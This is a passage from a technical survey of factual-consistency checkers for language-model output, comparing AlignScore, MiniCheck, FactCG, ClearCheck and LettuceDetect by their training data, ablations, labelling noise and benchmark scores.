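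Wang and colleagues took up to 20,000 examples from each remaining dataset, which left 452,000, about a tenth of the original number. They converted all labels to three-way labels so that every example trains the layer that produces the score. Some conversions were crude. They counted sentence pairs with a similarity as low as 0.45 as aligned and pairs below 0.3 as contradictions, although two unrelated sentences do not contradict each other. This probably did little harm because the similarity datasets are small.

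They compared the two models on 33 datasets in four groups. The table gives the average AUC, multiplied by 100.

| Benchmark | Contents | AlignScore | LIM-RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | Five of Laban and colleagues' six datasets of summaries | 82.9 | 87.6 |
| TRUE | 11 datasets, including summaries, dialogue and paraphrases | 86.2 | 87.0 |
| SummEdits | Ten datasets of summaries, with errors inserted by GPT-3.5 | 80.6 | 84.6 |
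| LLMR | Seven datasets, with errors mostly written by ChatGPT | 68.5 | 73.2 |
| Average | | 79.6 | 83.1 |

The comparison is a little unfair to AlignScore. Wang and colleagues left out its usual text tidying, such as capitalising the first letter, so that every model received the same input, and its scores came out lower than in its original paper. Zha and colleagues' results for ALIGN suggest that this omission may matter a good deal. ALIGN averages 88.3 on the same five SummaC datasets and 87.2 on TRUE, slightly higher than LIM-RA on both, even though its training data wasn't cleaned as LIM-RA's was. The two papers report almost identical scores for QAFactEval, so their tests seem comparable. ALIGN had more training data than AlignScore, but some of LIM-RA's lead over AlignScore on these older benchmarks may come from leaving out the tidying.

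AlignScore's lowest average is on LLMR, which Wang and colleagues assembled to represent the output of language models. Having errors written by a language model can't be the only reason, because GPT-3.5 also wrote the errors in SummEdits, where AlignScore scored 80.6. LLMR has other difficulties. Four of its datasets pair hypotheses with academic papers of up to 4,000 or 16,000 tokens, and AlignScore scores between 59.4 and 75.2 on them. In another dataset, some errors are correct answers attached to the wrong article. The average is also rough, because each of the four sets of papers has only 200 examples but counts as much as a set of 20,000.

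### Names and numbers

AlignScore can also overreact to number formatting and barely penalize a misspelled name. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the source says that the Blue Ridge Mountains reach elevations of about 2,000 ft. AlignScore gave 0.98 to a claim that their typical elevations are "2,000 ft", but only 0.02 when the claim read "2000 ft". In another, the source says that Napoleon married the Archduchess Marie Louise. A claim with her correct name scored 0.99, and changing the name to "Mari Louze" lowered the score only to 0.97.

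To fix this, Wang and colleagues made about 40,000 more training examples from DocNLI, an entailment dataset with contexts of several sentences. A program found the names of people and organisations in supported claims, and a language model, Mistral-7B, changed a letter or two in each name to make the claim unsupported. Mistral-7B also rewrote numbers, either keeping the value so that the claim stayed supported ("100" to "one hundred") or changing it so that the claim became unsupported ("100" to "101").

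LIM-RA, which was trained on these examples, gave 0.86 to "2000 ft" and 0.44 to "Mari Louze". On held-out altered claims, its AUC was 84.8 for names and 91.8 for numbers, compared with 64.3 and 86.4 for AlignScore. Cleaning the data alone did not help with names, since the same model trained without the extra examples scored 64.0. But the test claims were generated by the same procedure as the training claims, so the improvement on natural errors is probably smaller. It is also doubtful that "Mari Louze" should count as unsupported, because most readers would take it for a misspelling, and a checker that rejects misspellings will raise false alarms.

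AlignScore's sensitivity to wording goes beyond numerals. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways that should not affect their accuracy. On summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, AlignScore's scores dropped sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased the summaries, shortened them or reworded them with logically equivalent negations. The scores were more stable on summaries of science fiction stories. Scores from a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck changed little overall, though it also had trouble with the negations.

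Despite these failures, AlignScore's scores can still be informative on average. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) compared them with human labels on claims from long answers and found an expected calibration error (the average gap between the score and the actual share of supported claims) of only 0.05.

### Where LIM-RA's gain came from

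LIM-RA also uses a different base model, DeBERTa, which is about the same size as RoBERTa but newer and slower. DeBERTa is better at entailment. *DeBERTaV3* (2021) reports 90.6% accuracy on MNLI for the base-size model, against 87.6% for base-size RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues started from a DeBERTa model already trained on entailment. They tested the changes separately, averaging AUC over SummaC, TRUE and SummEdits.

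| Starting model | Further training | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | All 4.7 million examples (AlignScore) | 83.2 |
| RoBERTa | Cleaned tenth | 84.1 |
| DeBERTa | Cleaned tenth | 83.6 |
| RoBERTa with entailment training | None | 71.6 |
| RoBERTa with entailment training | Cleaned tenth | 83.8 |
| DeBERTa with entailment training | None | 82.1 |
| DeBERTa with entailment training | Cleaned tenth | 86.0 |
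| DeBERTa with entailment training | Cleaned tenth plus names and numbers (LIM-RA) | 86.4 |

Using the cleaned tenth of the data with RoBERTa improves the average by 0.9 points. Switching to the entailment-trained DeBERTa adds another 1.9, and the altered names and numbers add 0.4. The new starting model therefore accounts for more than half of the total gain of 3.2 points. DeBERTa without the entailment training does slightly worse than RoBERTa on the cleaned data, so the benefit seems to come from combining DeBERTa with that training.

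Lei and colleagues tested the base model more directly by training AlignScore on DeBERTa, which raised its average on LLM-AggreFact from 72.5% to 73.4%.

The 10% figure also excludes DeBERTa's earlier entailment training, which used 885,242 pairs, according to the model's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Adding these to the cleaned tenth gives about 1.3 million examples, or 28% of AlignScore's total, although some of the datasets overlap. With this entailment training alone, DeBERTa scored 82.1, only 1.1 points below AlignScore trained on all seven tasks.

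The RoBERTa result shows that most of AlignScore's examples were unnecessary. It doesn't show whether the improvement came from better examples or from fewer of them, because Wang and colleagues report no run on an uncleaned tenth of the data. When they varied the amount of data, DeBERTa did best with 452,000 examples and RoBERTa with 1.6 million, and results fell beyond those points. The changing mix of data may be one cause, because raising the limit per dataset adds examples only from the largest datasets. A dataset of 20,000 examples makes up 4.4% of the 452,000-example training set but 0.4% of the full 4.7 million.

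Too little training data can also hurt. In *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian*, Zimin, Shamsutdinova and Andriushchenko (2025) trained a Russian version on about 119,000 examples, mostly machine-translated, with no more than 10,000 from each dataset. It worked fairly well on entailment between documents and claims, with an AUC of 0.897. On pairs made from RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading exams, its AUC was 0.524, and it accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. ALIGN, which handled the English exams well, had up to 351,000 pairs from RACE, though the translation or the smaller base model may also partly explain the Russian version's poor result.

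A checker may benefit more from training examples that closely resemble the errors it will meet than from a larger number of examples. *MiniCheck* further trained AlignScore on just 14,000 synthetic examples designed for checking claims against documents, which raised the model's balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact from 70.4% to 72.7%.

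## MiniCheck and its successors: training on synthetic errors

The 14,000 examples that improved AlignScore came from two procedures that *MiniCheck* introduced for making training data with language models. The procedures are meant to teach a model to check every fact in a sentence and to combine statements from different parts of a document, which ordinary entailment data rarely requires.

In the paper's example, an interviewer remarks that airlines will say bad weather and labour problems are out of their control. The guest accepts this excuse for weather but not for labour. A language model summarised the exchange by writing that some airlines consider both factors beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The interview supports three of the four atomic facts in that sentence, but not the fourth, that experts dispute the excuse about the weather. To catch the error, a checker has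 to test each fact and connect the guest's short reply with the interviewer's earlier remark.

Small models don't learn this from entailment data alone. *MiniCheck* trained Flan-T5-large, a 770-million-parameter text-generating model, on all 163,000 examples of ANLI, a dataset in which people write hypotheses meant to fool an entailment model. The trained model's balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 61.4%. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 million entailment examples did no better, at 61.0%.

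*MiniCheck* argues that training on rule-generated errors like FactCC's prepares a checker only for the kinds of error someone listed in advance, while newer language models make new kinds. Its own procedures for creating training data mostly keep the claim unchanged and remove evidence from the document.

### From a claim to documents

The claim-to-document procedure starts from about 400 human-written Wikipedia sentences. It works as follows on the invented claim "Hallam Civil, which will build the bridge, paid a safety fine in 2021."

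GPT-3.5 first divides the claim into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together:

| Atomic fact | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Hallam Civil will build the bridge | The lowest bidder will build the bridge. | Hallam Civil made the lowest bid. |
| Hallam Civil paid a safety fine in 2021 | Every contractor on the Marsh Lane project paid a safety fine in 2021. | Hallam Civil was a contractor on the Marsh Lane project in 2021. |

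GPT-4 then writes a document that paraphrases all four sentences. It is instructed not to state the conclusions. The result might read: "Four firms bid for the new footbridge, and the council has decided that the lowest bidder will build it. Hallam Civil made the lowest bid. In 2021 the firm was a contractor on the Marsh Lane project, where every contractor paid a safety fine that year." This document and the claim form a supported pair.

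For an unsupported pair, GPT-4 writes a new document from only three of the sentences. If it leaves out the sentence that places Hallam Civil at Marsh Lane, the document might read: "Four firms bid for the new footbridge, and the council has decided that the lowest bidder will build it. Hallam Civil made the lowest bid. On the Marsh Lane project, every contractor paid a safety fine in 2021." The document still mentions Hallam Civil, the bridge, the fine and the year, so a checker that matches words would pass the claim, even though nothing connects the firm to the fine any more.

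Leaving out a sentence doesn't always remove the document's support for the claim, because the other sentences may imply the missing fact. GPT-4 therefore checks whether the missing fact follows from the remaining sentence of the pair and the claim's other facts, and the document stays in the dataset only if it doesn't. *MiniCheck* uses this short test instead of one on the whole document because GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes on short texts. The procedure discarded 53% of the shortened documents because they still supported the claim. Similar checks at the earlier steps rejected only 5 or 6%.

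The last step pairs each document with smaller claims made from subsets of the facts. In the example, these are the bridge alone and the fine alone:

| Claim | Full document | Document without the lowest bid | Document without Hallam Civil at Marsh Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge and fine | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Bridge only | Supported | Unsupported | Supported |
| Fine only | Supported | Supported | Unsupported |

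A claim with n facts has 2n sentences that can be left out one at a time, which gives 2n + 1 documents including the complete one. The facts can be combined into 2ⁿ − 1 different claims, so there are (2n + 1)(2ⁿ − 1) document-claim pairs before any rejections, or 15 for two facts and 49 for three. Every claim appears with both verdicts, so the model can't learn to guess the verdict from the claim's wording. Entailment datasets written by people are known to allow such guessing.

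### From a document to claims

The document-to-claim procedure starts from about 300 news articles of roughly 500 words each, because documents that GPT-4 writes to set instructions may not resemble the ones a checker is used on. It splits each article into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each chunk in one sentence. *MiniCheck* assumes these summaries are faithful, since language models rarely make mistakes when summarising such short texts.

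The procedure then divides each summary sentence into atomic facts and removes the sentences of the chunk one at a time. After each removal, GPT-4 decides which facts the shortened chunk still supports. Suppose a chunk reports that the council approved the bridge and, in a later sentence, that the vote was seven to four. The summary is "The council approved the bridge by seven votes to four." Without the later sentence, the chunk no longer supports the whole summary, but it still supports the smaller claim "The council approved the bridge." GPT-4 also compares each summary with the article's other two chunks, which may repeat some of its facts in different words.

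Document-to-claim relies more on GPT-4's judgement than claim-to-document does. In claim-to-document, the fact that should have lost its support is known in advance, and GPT-4 checks a few sentences to confirm that it has. In document-to-claim, GPT-4's verdict on a passage of about 160 words is used directly as the label.

To test the labels, three of the paper's authors judged 40 pairs from each procedure without seeing the labels, then settled their disagreements. The automatic labels matched their final verdicts for 80% of the claim-to-document pairs and 78% of the others. Individual annotators matched the final verdicts 85% and 88% of the time, so some of the mismatches come from cases where careful people disagree. In one pair, the claim is that a couple married in the Scottish village of Spean Bridge, but the document mentions only that they lived there after the wedding. With so few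 pairs, these percentages are rough, but they suggest that perhaps a fifth of the training labels are debatable or wrong.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) adapted the recipe to health claims in *Enhancing Health Fact-Checking with LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*. They summarised documents, split the summaries into facts and had a language model record which sentences supported which facts. Adding these pairs to existing training data raised F1 by up to 0.019 on one dataset and 0.049 on another.

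### Three models and their ablations

*MiniCheck* trained three checkers on this data, using about 7,000 examples from each procedure. Two of them also trained on 21,000 ANLI examples, chosen because the people who wrote them had fooled an entailment model with them. Using more of ANLI didn't help. The table gives balanced accuracy on the original ten datasets of LLM-AggreFact at a threshold of 0.5.

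| Checker | Base model | Parameters | Training examples | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-RBTA | RoBERTa, as trained for AlignScore | 355 million | 14,000 synthetic | 72.7% |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | DeBERTa | 355 million | 14,000 synthetic, 21,000 ANLI | 72.6% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | Flan-T5 | 770 million | 14,000 synthetic, 21,000 ANLI | 74.7% |

All three models train on the document-to-claim examples last, which worked better than mixing all the training data together. *MiniCheck* suggests that finishing on the real news articles in these examples keeps the models from overfitting to documents written by GPT-4.

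Removing the claim-to-document data from MiniCheck-FT5's training lowered its score from 74.7% to 72.7%. Removing the document-to-claim data instead lowered it to 71.5%. With both sets removed and only the 21,000 ANLI examples left, the model scored 59.9%, so either set provides most of the benefit by itself.

The 14.8-point drop exaggerates how much the synthetic data teaches the model about reading documents. When the threshold was tuned for each dataset, the gap shrank to 6.0 points, with the ANLI-only model scoring 69.1% and the full model 75.1%. The ANLI-only model could often rank claims correctly, but 0.5 was the wrong threshold for its scores. More than half of the gain from synthetic data therefore came from making scores suit a threshold of 0.5. That helps users who have no labelled claims to tune on, but it is different from learning to combine information across sentences. On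 WiCE, where evidence is often scattered, removing either synthetic set raised the score from 72.2% to 75.5% or 74.0%, though these changes may be noise because WiCE has only 358 test claims.

*MiniCheck* also tested whether the elaborate procedures were necessary. In a simplified version, GPT-4 either wrote supporting and unsupporting documents in a single step or inserted errors into summary sentences. The model learned much less about multi-sentence claims from the same number of these simpler examples. A model trained on the inserted errors did worse than chance on held-out claim-to-document examples, whereas a model trained on the full document-to-claim data beat every earlier checker on them. Those held-out examples were also synthetic, so the result shows that the skill transfers from one procedure to the other but is weaker evidence about natural errors.

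### Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B

The company Bespoke Labs later applied the same two procedures to a larger model to produce Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. According to its model card, the base model is InternLM2.5, which has 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B, rather than GPT-4, generated the synthetic data. The checker can read documents of up to 32,000 tokens without chunking.

Accounts of its training data differ. The model card lists 21,000 examples from ANLI and 14,000 synthetic ones, half from each procedure. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), a study of checkers and judges on corrected test data, reverses the two numbers. The reversal is almost certainly a mistake, because the card comes from the developer and matches the recipe for the 770-million-parameter model.

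The new checker averages 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact, which had eleven datasets by then, compared with 75.0% for MiniCheck-FT5. Bespoke Labs attributes much of the improvement to how it selected and filtered the data, and LLM-AggreFact also calls curation the key to the small model's performance. That may be right, but the base model, the writer of the data and the input length also changed. The original synthetic examples are public, in the Hugging Face collection *MiniCheck & LLM-AggreFact* by lytang, but Bespoke Labs does not disclose its curation methods, so outsiders can't easily measure how much they contributed.

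### FactCG: longer chains of facts

Lei and colleagues asked whether MiniCheck's training claims are as complicated as the claims language models write. They had GPT-4o turn each document into a graph, with people, places and other entities as points and the relations between them as links, and then identify the links each claim depends on. A claim's hop count is the number of links in the largest connected group among them.

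They compared the document-to-claim examples with supported claims from RAGTruth, a dataset of retrieval-based answers, news summaries and texts written from structured data. The table gives the share of claims with each hop count.

| Hops | Texts from data | Summaries | Answers | MiniCheck's document-to-claim data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.6% | 42.7% | 51.1% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 36.6% | 32.9% | 22.6% |
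| 3 | 17.3% | 15.2% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| 4 or more | 7.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 1.1% |

The gap is real, but part of it comes from MiniCheck's method, which deliberately breaks summaries into smaller claims, some with a single fact. These claims average 12 words. The comparison leaves out the claims from the claim-to-document procedure, which average 19 words and need two sentences to support each fact. A high hop count also doesn't always mean difficult reasoning. "Hallam Civil, which will build the bridge, paid a safety fine in 2021" has two links that meet at Hallam Civil, so it counts as two hops even if the source states both facts outright.

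To supply longer chains, Lei and colleagues reused MiniCheck's news articles. They drew chains of three or four links from each article's graph, and GPT-4o wrote a claim mentioning every entity in the chain. The article and this claim form a supported pair. To make the unsupported pair, they chose one link at random and had GPT-4o delete it from the article with as few changes as possible. In one example from their instructions, the text says that a moth is found in India, the seventh-largest country by area. Without the phrase about area, the text would no longer support the claim that the moth lives in the world's seventh-largest country.

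This gave 2,068 examples. Another 14,646 came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets of questions that take several steps to answer. GPT-4o rewrote each question and its answer as a statement. The unsupported examples came from deleted relations in HotpotQA and from questions in MuSiQue that the passages can't answer.

FactCG's labels depend on GPT-4o writing accurate claims and deleting relations completely, not on a model judging whether a document supports a claim. The deletions may be unreliable, since more than half of MiniCheck's failed to remove the support, and FactCG's procedure has no check for this. One of its filters may make the problem worse. To keep only difficult HotpotQA examples, Lei and colleagues discarded those that an entailment model labelled correctly. If a deletion fails, the document still supports the claim, but the example is labelled unsupported. An entailment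 model that correctly predicts "supported" is then marked wrong, and the mislabelled example stays in the training set.

### What the new data added

FactCG trains the same three base models on all of MiniCheck's data plus the new examples. The table compares average balanced accuracy on the 11 datasets.

| Base model | MiniCheck, tuned thresholds | FactCG, tuned thresholds | MiniCheck, threshold 0.5 | FactCG, threshold 0.5 |
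|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74.4% | 75.4% | 73.5% | 73.4% |
| DeBERTa | 74.1% | 77.2% | 73.1% | 75.6% |
| Flan-T5 | 75.5% | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

FactCG is ahead on every base model when thresholds are tuned, but only on DeBERTa at a threshold of 0.5. More than four-fifths of the question-answering examples are supported, and this imbalance may have shifted the scores away from 0.5, though Lei and colleagues don't test that.

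Their ablation removes the new data from FactCG, again with tuned thresholds. The changes are in percentage points.

| Data removed | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from news articles | −0.73 | −0.54 | −1.07 |
| Claims from question answering | −0.70 | −0.09 | −0.90 |
| Both | −1.85 | −3.08 | −1.26 |

With DeBERTa, either set alone gives nearly the whole gain, even though one is seven times as large as the other. Almost a third of that gain comes from one dataset, the news summaries of AggreFact-CNN, where removing both sets lowers the score by 10 points. Chains also worked better than branching groups of links, by 0.1 to 0.7 points.

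Differences this small are hard to interpret because each experiment ran only once. Removing both sets should reproduce MiniCheck's training, but the resulting RoBERTa model scores about 73.5%, while the released MiniCheck model scores 74.4% in the same paper. Chance variation may therefore be as large as some of the reported effects.

### A test of connected reasoning

A checker can get a higher average without combining facts, because it may reach the right verdict from one familiar-looking sentence. Lei and colleagues tested this more directly. They took supported claims from WiCE for which annotators had marked evidence in more than one sentence, then deleted sentences so that every marked set of evidence lost at least one. A checker that relies on all the evidence should call the claim supported with the original document and unsupported with the shortened one.

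They report two measures. Accuracy is the share of all claims for which both verdicts are right. Precision starts only from the claims that the checker correctly passed with the full document, and gives the share of these that it then rejected:

precision = (passed with the full document and rejected with the shortened one) / (passed with the full document)

Dividing accuracy by precision gives the share of claims that the checker passed with the full document, which the last column shows.

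| Checker | Accuracy | Precision | Passed with full document |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 14% | 18% | 76% |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | 24% | 34% | 71% |
| FactCG, RoBERTa | 24% | 54% | 45% |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa | 27% | 38% | 70% |
| FactCG, DeBERTa | 34% | 45% | 76% |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 29% | 37% | 78% |
| FactCG, Flan-T5 | 32% | 46% | 71% |

AlignScore kept more than four-fifths of its correct "supported" verdicts after evidence they should have depended on was removed. Training on MiniCheck's data roughly doubled the share of verdicts that changed, and training on FactCG's data raised it further.

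The 54% for FactCG with RoBERTa is less impressive than it looks, because this checker passed fewer than half of the claims to begin with, and a checker that rejects more claims in general will also reject more of the shortened documents. Tossing a coin for every document would give a precision of 50%. The DeBERTa models give the best evidence for FactCG, because the new data raised their precision while they also passed more of the original claims.

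Even the better checkers kept about half of their "supported" verdicts when evidence was removed. Not all of these verdicts are reasoning failures, because sentences the annotators didn't mark may still support the claim. These checkers also read documents in chunks of only 400 to 550 tokens, so when the evidence is spread over several chunks, any correct "supported" verdict must be based on part of it.

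### ClearCheck: following one fact to the next

Seo and colleagues found a similar weakness in the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. It did well on summaries and retrieved answers but much worse on HoVer, whose claims draw on several Wikipedia articles, and on CoverBench, whose sources include financial tables and structured data. They trained their own checker, ClearCheck, on synthetic claims that span several documents.

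To build each claim, a language model extracts a fact from a Wikipedia article, generates a question about something in that fact, and answers the question from another article found by search. In the paper's example, the model extracts the fact that computers can execute programs from the article on computers. It then generates the question "What is a computer program?" and uses the article on programs to answer that it is a set of instructions for a computer. Repeating the cycle produces a list of linked facts, each with its documents, from which the model writes a claim. Removing some of the documents or changing a detail in the claim produces an unsupported example.

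Llama 3.1 405B generated 25,200 such examples. Seo and colleagues added them to 57,000 from ANLI and trained Llama 3.1 8B to give a verdict either directly or after written reasoning. For comparison, they trained the same model on the ANLI examples alone. The table gives macro F1 on ClearFacts, their corrected set of 1,590 claims.

| Checker | LLM-AggreFact claims | SciFact | CoverBench | HoVer | All claims |
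|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7B version | 82.0 | 89.8 | 59.3 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ANLI only | 80.8 | 86.5 | 58.5 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| ClearCheck | 81.1 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 81.0 | 83.8 |

The multi-document examples raised the score by 7.5 points on CoverBench, 5.4 on HoVer, and a point or less elsewhere. (The paper's "+12.8%" and "+7.1%" are relative increases.) The scores for all claims look too high given the scores for the separate groups. An appendix gives higher group scores that fit better and show the same pattern, with ClearCheck scoring 68 to 69 on CoverBench and 84 on HoVer, against 60 and 77 for MiniCheck. HoVer uses Wikipedia, as ClearCheck's training data does, so familiar material may explain part of the gain there. CoverBench is the harder test of whether the skill transfers, and ClearCheck's score on it remains low.

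Surprisingly, the ANLI-only model matches the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck overall without training on any synthetic errors, although the same kind of data left the 770-million-parameter model barely above 60% balanced accuracy. The two results use different metrics and test sets, and the larger model also learned from explanations written by Llama 3.1 405B. Still, a large base model probably already has much of the skill that MiniCheck's data teaches a small one, and mainly needs to learn what the task is. If so, synthetic data helps most where the larger model is still weak.

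Seo and colleagues also trained ClearCheck on InternLM2.5, the base model of the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. This version scored up to 82.8, so little of ClearCheck's lead comes from its base model.

### How far the labelling model limits the checker

A language model's mistakes might limit a checker trained on data that the model wrote and labeled. Lei and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid model-made labels, and they credit that choice for FactCG's lead over GPT-4o, which wrote FactCG's training data. But FactCG leads only with tuned thresholds, scoring 77.2% against GPT-4o's 75.9%. With a threshold of 0.5, it scores 75.6%.

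Other small checkers (students) can also be compared with the large models that supplied their data or verdicts (teachers). *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) presents a 4-billion-parameter checker of the same name. Llama 3.3 70B generated its training claims, and it was trained to prefer the verdicts and explanations of Qwen3-32B to those of a much weaker model. All scores in the table are balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact except ClearCheck's, which are macro F1 on ClearFacts.

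| Student | Score | Teacher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | GPT-4 | 75.3 |
| MiniCheck, 7B version | 77.4 | Llama 3.1 405B | 74.4 |
| FactCG, DeBERTa, threshold 0.5 | 75.6 | GPT-4o | 75.9 |
| HalluGuard | 75.7 | Qwen3-32B | 77.6 |
| ClearCheck | 83.8 | Llama 3.1 405B, with examples in the prompt | 86.5 |

The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scores three points higher than its teacher, the model that labelled its synthetic data. A student can therefore outperform its teacher without FactCG's labelling method.

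One reason is that the teacher's task is easier than the student's. GPT-4 judges a fact against a few sentences, or writes a document knowing what to leave out, and the student then learns from the complete document and claim. Random labelling mistakes also do less harm than one might expect. Suppose a pair deserves the label "supported" with probability p, and the teacher flips a share e of all labels at random. The student then sees "supported" with probability

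q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With a label error rate of e = 0.2, about what people found in MiniCheck's data, q = 0.2 + 0.6p. This is above 0.5 exactly when p is above 0.5, so a student that learned the noisy labels perfectly would still give the right verdicts at that threshold. *TrueTeacher* (2023), which earlier trained a checker on labels from a 540-billion-parameter model, also mentions the student's robustness to noise. Systematic mistakes are more serious, because if the teacher always assumes that couples marry where they later live, the student will learn to do the same.

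The teacher's score also depends on its prompt. In the comparison that the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck wins, Llama 3.1 405B had instructions but no worked examples. Seo and colleagues tested both models on the corrected LLM-AggreFact claims. MiniCheck scored 86.7, while Llama scored 83.7 without examples and 89.1 with nine. These results may slightly favour Llama, because it was used to help find the labels that needed correcting. Even so, MiniCheck's lead over Llama without examples seems to come largely from having learned this task's criteria for counting a claim as supported, which a few examples can also show Llama. On CoverBench, where reasoning matters more, Llama led by 17 points even without examples.

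Newer projects try to remove bad labels by requiring models to agree. *FISCAL* (2025), which trains the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck further on financial claims, keeps a claim only if two language models agree on its label. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) has models from three families write errors and keeps only those that all three rate highly, so that the tendencies of one family don't shape the data. Models can agree and still be wrong, so human checks are more informative. For *InFi-Check* (2026), experts examined 100 of 15,660 synthetic examples and agreed with 95% of them on whether the planted error was valid.

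Cleaner labels have so far brought only modest gains. Bergeron and colleagues removed about 8,000 of 83,000 examples, keeping only those where two other models both preferred the teacher's answer, and HalluGuard's score rose from 75.3% to 75.7%. Filtering also has drawbacks. Si and colleagues started from FactCG's public data and discarded every example on which their own teacher disagreed with the existing label. They acknowledge that this can leave too many easy examples. It also removes examples where the teacher is wrong and the label is right, which could have trained the student to avoid the teacher's errors.

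## Checkers that show where or why a claim fails

Most of the checkers described so far give a claim a single score. If "Hallam Civil, which will build the bridge, paid a safety fine in 2021" scores 0.12, the user learns that the article doesn't support the sentence, but not whether the company, the fine or the year is wrong. Someone has to reread the article to find out, and dismissing a false alarm takes as long as fixing a real error. Some newer checkers, called span detectors, mark the unsupported words. Others explain their verdicts.

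### RAGTruth's word-level labels

A model that marks unsupported words needs training examples in which people have marked such words. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave six language models the same 2,965 tasks and collected 17,790 responses. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and bars from structured records and customer reviews. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects then highlighted every unsupported stretch of text, or span. In one example, a retrieved passage gives weeks 24 to 30 of pregnancy as the best time for ultrasound pictures. A response recommended weeks 20 to 32, and the annotators marked that phrase.

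Annotators also recorded whether each span contradicted the source or had no basis in it, and whether the error was evident or subtle. True statements missing from the source counted as errors but carried an extra tag so users could exclude them. Two people annotated each response independently. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained an error but only 78.8% on the spans, so people find it harder to mark where an error starts and stops than to notice it. A third person reviewed the larger disagreements.

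The annotators found 14,289 spans, and 43.1% of the responses had at least one. The share was 29.1% for answers to questions and 68.6% for descriptions written from records. The second figure is higher partly because the annotators counted an error when a model took an empty field in a record to mean "no".

### LettuceDetect

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) is a span detector trained on these labels. It uses ModernBERT, an encoder similar to RoBERTa but able to process much longer texts. The model takes the retrieved passages, the question and the answer as one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). A small output layer then gives each token of the answer, but not of the passages or question, a probability of being unsupported. In training, answer tokens inside an annotator's span are labeled 1 and the others 0.

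Suppose the footbridge article dates the fine to 2019. The detector might give the last six words of the sentence about Hallam Civil these probabilities:

| paid | a | safety | fine | in | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.96 |

Only "2021" is above the 0.5 threshold, so only the year is highlighted. The program joins neighbouring tokens above the threshold into one span.

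MiniCheck-FT5 compares one sentence with one chunk at a time, while LettuceDetect processes the whole answer with all the passages in a single run. No example in RAGTruth needs chunking, since the longest has 2,632 tokens, but a source of 10,000 tokens still would. Because LettuceDetect's input includes the earlier sentences of the answer, pronouns such as "he" don't have to be replaced with names first.

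Including the question helps most with short answers. A sentence checker can't verify "In 2021" until someone rewrites it as a full statement. If the question is when Hallam Civil paid its fine, and the answer "In 2021" comes from a passage about another firm's fine, the detector can't catch the mistake without the question.

LettuceDetect is also trained on real errors made by language models, whereas MiniCheck is trained largely on synthetic ones. LettuceDetect comes in versions with 150 million and 396 million parameters and processes 30 to 60 responses a second on one GPU.

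### Scoring the marked words

The usual score for a span detector is character-level F1. Precision is the share of the detector's marked characters that annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' characters that the detector marked. If the annotators marked "2021" and the detector marks "in 2021", four of its seven characters are correct, so precision is 4/7, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.73. If it marks "a safety fine in 2021", precision drops to 4/21 and F1 to 0.32, even though a user would find the error quickly in either case. A low score can therefore result from imprecise boundaries as well as missed errors.

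Kovács and Recski compare LettuceDetect with Niu and colleagues' baselines on RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses. The response score is the F1 for deciding whether a response contains any error.

| Detector | Response F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 63.4 | 28.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 78.7 | 52.7 |
| LettuceDetect, 150 million parameters | 76.1 | 55.4 |
| LettuceDetect, 396 million parameters | 79.2 | 58.9 |

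The larger LettuceDetect does slightly better than a model about 30 times its size on whole responses, and clearly better on spans. But the whole-response scores are inflated for every detector, because errors are so common in the descriptions written from records. On those descriptions, GPT-4-turbo had a recall of 100% and a precision of 64.3%, which gives an F1 score of 78.3, about what a program would get by flagging every description.

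Summaries are the hardest task. On summaries, the larger LettuceDetect model has a span F1 of 44.6 and a recall of 35.5%, so a user who reads only the highlighted parts would miss almost two-thirds of the unsupported text.

Even an imperfect detector can help a system choose between answers. Niu and colleagues used their trained Llama 2 to choose between pairs of responses from two weak models. Picking at random gave a response with an error 52.4% of the time, and picking the one with fewer marked spans lowered this to 41.1%. Accepting only responses with no marked spans lowered it to 19.3%, but left 122 of the 450 tasks without an acceptable response. Those were probably the harder tasks, so some of the last improvement comes from skipping them.

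### Newer span detectors

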